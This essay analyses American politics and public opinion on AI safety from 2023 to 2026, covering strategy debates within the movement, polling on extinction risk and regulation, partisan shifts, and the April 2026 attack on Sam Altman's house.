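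The pressure worked in all of Lovely's cases, but it sometimes fails. In 2013 about nine in ten Americans supported wider background checks on gun buyers, yet a bill to require them failed in the Senate with 54 votes. The tariffs and the crackdown were also policies that Trump had started and could stop alone. That makes them a fair model for an order to pause AI development, but a poor one for a law, which 41 senators can block.

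The fate of the Great American AI Act doesn't entirely support Leicht's argument either. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that House Democrats were reluctant to hand Republicans a victory and that Republican leaders had doubts of their own. Leicht concedes that the draft was probably never going to pass. Ordinary party rivalry was enough to stall it, regardless of what the safety groups had said. This is a reason to take his general fear seriously, because it shows that two parties can fail to agree on a bill for reasons unrelated to its content. But it also suggests that a carefully nonpartisan safety movement would have met the same obstacle.

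After the election, some Republicans reacted as Lovely would predict. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology clients, who thought her party's message on AI had put voters off and that "'beat China' did not resonate at all". A party that blames its AI policy for lost seats has a reason to change it. This is early evidence from one lobbyist in the week of a defeat, and other Republicans may instead decide that AI safety is their opponents' cause.

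Leicht and Lovely disagree less about money than their essays suggest. Leicht wants safety donors to support many organisations with different political styles. Lovely wants them to fund groups on both the right and the left, and expects few groups to refuse a donor for also funding the other side, unless the donor is as notorious as George Soros or Charles Koch. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together already give donors more choice, though both are closer to the populism Leicht fears than to the dealmakers whose absence he regrets. The remaining disagreement is about attacks, which Lovely thinks help a popular cause and Leicht thinks frighten off the legislators who would have to write a compromise.

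The new Congress changes what each approach can achieve. Hashim expects a bill stronger than Obernolte and Trahan's to pass early in 2027, since Democrats no longer have to bargain with a Republican majority. He thought they might end up with as many as 56 senators and 261 House members. A spokesman for Leading the Future responded to the results by pointing out that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". With 56 senators, Democrats would need four Republicans. A few committed Republican senators would be more useful for this than a reputation for neutrality, so Ricketts may be Public First's best investment. Trump could still veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and, if every member votes, 290 representatives, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House.

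## What the public thinks, 2023 to 2026

Few Americans have heard of the movements that AI safety grew out of, so those movements can hardly have shaped what most people think of AI. Large majorities still want the government to keep AI under human control, and many fear that it could destroy humanity. In 2023 Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to see that danger, but by autumn 2026 Democrats were more likely to.

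### Who has heard of effective altruism

In early 2025 the research group Rethink Priorities showed about 5,600 American adults a list of terms and asked which they had heard of. About 12% picked "effective altruism", but 8% picked "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. People often say they know a term because its words sound familiar. Rethink Priorities then asked anyone who claimed to understand effective altruism to explain it, and estimated from the answers that only 1–2% of adults really knew of the movement. Longtermism was picked by 5%, fewer than picked the invented term.

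Polls without such checks give much higher figures. In 2023 YouGov reported that 22% of 1,000 Americans were familiar with effective altruism. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* disputes this, because the figure in an earlier survey of 6,130 people fell from 19% to 2.6% after the most stringent checks.

The movement's thinkers are just as obscure. About 1–2% of the people Rethink Priorities surveyed recognised William MacAskill or Nick Bostrom, roughly as many as recognised a fictitious name. Twenty percent recognised Sam Bankman-Fried, who is in prison, so he may well be the best-known person associated with effective altruism.

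Of those who knew the movement, 65–70% viewed it favourably and 20–28% unfavourably, and people who had heard of FTX rated it lower. These percentages describe only 56 to 112 people, or 1–2% of the 5,600 surveyed. Everyone else read a short description saying that effective altruists use evidence to find the best ways of doing good and that AI is among the risks they work on. Of these respondents, 57% liked what they read and 7% disliked it. More Democrats than Republicans liked it (67% and 50%). But the description was flattering and did not mention FTX, billionaires or posthumans, so the answers reflect opinions of the movement's ideals rather than its reputation.

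These results predate the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruists, which began in September 2026 and must have made the name more familiar. In October, Singer, citing *The Economist*, wrote that the movement had majority support among people familiar with its tenets. That matches the 2025 results, but many people who could explain effective altruism in 2025 had presumably sought it out. People who first read about it in the *New York Post*, which AFP quotes as calling it a "wacky cult", may feel differently. Rethink Priorities' results don't cover transhumanism, so there is no comparable figure for it.

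### How many people fear extinction

Politico's poll of 13–15 September 2026 came days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The London research firm Public First, which shares its name with the American campaign network, questioned 2,064 adults online. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%.

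Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's own summary that 63% "say AI could destroy humanity one day". That wording is looser than the answers people gave, because someone who sees a small risk also thinks AI could destroy humanity. "Moderate" is vague too, since one person may use it to mean a 5% chance and another 40%.

Other pollsters asked about the same fear in 2026, and their results ranged from 27% to 73%. The figures below come from Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, and Politico.

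| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico, September | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos, October | The growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 33% |

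These results conflict less than they seem to. The two strongest answers in Politico's poll add up to 37%, close to the 33% in October. So roughly a third of Americans consider extinction a serious danger, and about another third are uneasy about it.

It is harder to know how deeply they feel this. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or 25% of all voters polled, left AI out. Some may believe that no politician can do anything about it. Others may have called extinction likely to express their dislike of AI. The poll also predates the warnings of September, which may have changed some people's priorities.

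People worry more about more familiar harms. In the October poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about AI agents doing so on their own, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose AI agents. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), was mainly afraid of losing his job to self-driving trucks. He mentioned *The Terminator* when discussing the larger danger, and the film has probably introduced far more people to that idea than Bostrom has.

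### Support for a pause and for regulation

Support for a pause shrinks as pollsters offer more alternatives. Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that just under two-thirds of Americans would support an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. When Politico made people choose between pausing development and continuing it for its benefits, 48% chose the pause and 31% were against it. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reported that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, but its figure may still be accurate, since many people will accept a pause if asked about nothing else and would be content with less.

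Binding safety standards are far more popular. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in February and March 2026 that 65% of Americans, including majorities in both parties, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The share was almost the same in the October poll, where two-thirds agreed, including 80% of Democrats, 66% of independents and 54% of Republicans. The alarm in September seems to have changed few minds about regulation.

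The AI safety community's more modest proposals are clearly "centrist" in one of the three senses of the word, because they have support across the political spectrum. Opinion on international coordination is split by party. In a May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. This split is a problem for anyone who wants a long pause, which would need a treaty.

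People also disagree about whom to trust with regulation. In a March 2025 survey by Pew Research Center (2025), 44% of Americans had at least some trust in their country to regulate AI effectively and 47% had little or none. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the US to do this, while a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union. Many Democrats wanted the US government to regulate AI more but didn't trust it to do so well.

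### The gap between the parties

Pew Research Center has asked the same question since 2021, so its surveys are the best measure of change. The table, from its *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), shows the share of each party who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, counting independents with the party they lean towards.

| | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
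|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 45% | 59% | 55% | 50% | 49% |
| Democrats | 31% | 46% | 46% | 51% | 56% |

The gap between the parties was 13 points in 2023 and 7 points in the opposite direction in 2026, a swing of 20 points. It nearly vanished in 2025, so anyone who looked only at that year's survey would have concluded that AI was one of the few subjects on which the parties agreed.

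Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while it hardly changed among moderates in both parties. Trump's enthusiasm for AI is an obvious explanation but an incomplete one, because Republican concern had already begun to fall in 2024, before he returned to office.

Polls about extinction have worded their questions differently, which limits comparison. In July 2023 YouGov asked 1,001 people whether AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. About three in four members of each party agreed, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), and WIOD's *Poll* (2023) gives the exact figures as 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans. In Politico's poll, 70% of those who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump's voters, according to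 Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*. In the October poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk. A gap between the parties has probably opened since 2023, but nobody can say how large it is without a repeat of the 2023 question.

Even so, most Republicans haven't dismissed the danger. In a 2026 poll of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, between 54% and 60% of Republicans agreed that AI could eventually put humanity's survival at risk, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*. Guardrails Action, which campaigns for strict regulation, helped run the poll. In *Trump and AI*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters from mid-September, 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, and 18% put innovation first.

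Many Republicans seem to have no firm opinion of Trump's own AI policy. The same poll offered "not sure" as an answer, and 42% of Republicans chose it, slightly more than the share who approved. In October, 80% of Republicans who identified with Trump's MAGA movement approved of his handling of AI, but only 49% of other Republicans did. When asked which party they trusted more to handle AI, 49% of Americans said neither, 26% named the Democrats and 19% the Republicans.

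Social media posts are rougher evidence of how the two sides talk. Two researchers collected about 500,000 posts on AI from Bluesky, whose users lean left, and 70,000 from Truth Social, the network Trump founded. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 extract the claims in 10,000 posts from each and rate their tone. Hardly anyone on Bluesky wrote favourably about AI, and a search by hand also found almost nothing favourable. Posts on Truth Social ranged from enthusiasm to loathing.

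The more detailed results aren't reliable. The researchers wrote that 64% of claims on Bluesky were "very negative", but a reader pointed out that in their own chart, that figure seemed to be for "somewhat negative" claims, and the harshest language seemed more common on Truth Social. GPT-5 also listed 107 points of agreement between the platforms and 102 of disagreement. These counts mean little, because the researchers had asked for both kinds and GPT-5 sometimes took jokes literally. People who post about AI on a partisan network are also more political than most voters.

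### Messages, messengers and labels

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the Distraction Argument on ordinary readers in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people worry more about catastrophe but did not make them worry less about present harms, which remained their greater concern throughout.

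This is good evidence that readers aren't distracted, at least just after seeing a headline, but research money and legislators' time are more limited than people's capacity for worry and could still be diverted.

People seem able to believe that a warning is sincere even when they distrust the person giving it. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet in Politico's poll, about half thought that executives who warn of human extinction sincerely believe it, and only 26% called the warnings marketing. These warnings may be more convincing because most companies would hide the possibility that their product could kill everyone.

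Attacks on AI safety advocates may therefore weaken public concern about AI less than the attackers hope. Forlini suggests that anti-AI feeling grew after the administration turned on effective altruism, and cites Politico's 63%. But Politico did its interviews just as that campaign was starting, and a single poll can't show growth. The figure works better as a baseline for measuring the campaign's effects.

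No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of the link to transhumanism, or of labels such as "doomer" and "effective altruist", on support for AI safety policy. Ordinary polls can't do it, because people who dislike transhumanists differ from other people in many ways. A researcher could instead describe one proposal, such as compulsory audits of AI companies, and randomly vary what respondents read about its sponsors:

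- nothing;
- that they are researchers who fear an AI catastrophe;
- that they are such researchers and belong to a little-known philosophical movement;
- that they are such researchers and belong to a movement that hopes people will one day escape ageing and copy their minds into computers.

Comparing the last two groups would separate distaste for transhumanism from a general suspicion of unfamiliar movements. The text they read should explain transhumanism, since many people wouldn't recognise the word. Other groups could read about "doomers", "effective altruists" or an endorsement from either party. The researcher should also ask separately about the proposal, the sponsors and the danger, because people may dislike a sponsor and still want the audits.

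Such a study would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point drop from 65% support for audits. It would need about four times as many people to detect a five-point difference between the drops among Republicans and Democrats.

### The protest and the firebomb

The publicly visible part of the movement is small and rather odd. Transformer describes the crowd at the Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco in March 2026 as mostly men, very earnest and nearly all white. One protester's sign expressed the hope that the companies' computer chips would shatter. Another played on "consistently candid", the OpenAI board's phrase about Sam Altman, a reference few passers-by could have understood. The protesters mainly demanded that each chief executive promise to pause if all the others did. An AI-generated picture of the event showed a dense crowd and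 a banner reading "SAVE OUR JOBS", which is closer to what most Americans would expect of a protest against AI.

On 10 April, between three and four in the morning, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. His backpack reportedly contained a manifesto listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. Within 48 hours, police arrested two more people for shooting at the house. They reportedly had no connection to the first suspect, and police released them while the investigation continued.

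PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Others in AI safety also quickly condemned it. Many strangers on Reddit and Instagram were delighted, and some asked where they could contribute to the suspect's bail. These people chose to post, so their comments are weak evidence of how common such feelings are. But the comments do suggest that the angriest people were not those who had read the most about superintelligence.

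Transformer argues that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of warning people before building a movement that could turn their fear into political action. One attack is weak evidence for this. Its better argument is that decades of talk about climate catastrophe have not led to the violence against oil executives one might expect if such talk reliably radicalised people. The comparison is imperfect because few climate campaigners say that a handful of named companies could kill everyone within a few years.

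### The case for a broader base

People who want a larger movement start with the concerns voters already have. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group, and women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, though few women work in AI safety. Alex McCoy of Humans First thinks campaigners who talk only about extinction will never match the industry's money, and that protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres will draw far bigger crowds. John Sherman, the former television producer, calls these subjects "side roads" to the same destination. Akshyae Singh, who runs an eight-week programme that trains online video makers to explain AI safety, says his parents follow the argument easily when someone puts it in plain language.

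Some longtime members of the community have moved in this direction. In February 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares met Bernie Sanders at their institute's office in Berkeley, seven months before he announced his bill to ban superintelligence.

Anton Leicht objects that a movement that takes up every complaint about AI will drop the one concern that set AI safety apart. Legislators could satisfy most of its members with a law on chatbots for children and a halt to new data centres, without regulating the most powerful systems. Polls partly support him. In October 72% of Americans opposed a new data centre in their own community, but a company blocked in one county can still train the same model in another.

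The polls also show wide support for keeping AI under human control, a demand that a broad movement could share without giving up the original cause. In October the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that about eight in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to do this. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and fewer than half said it of competing with China.
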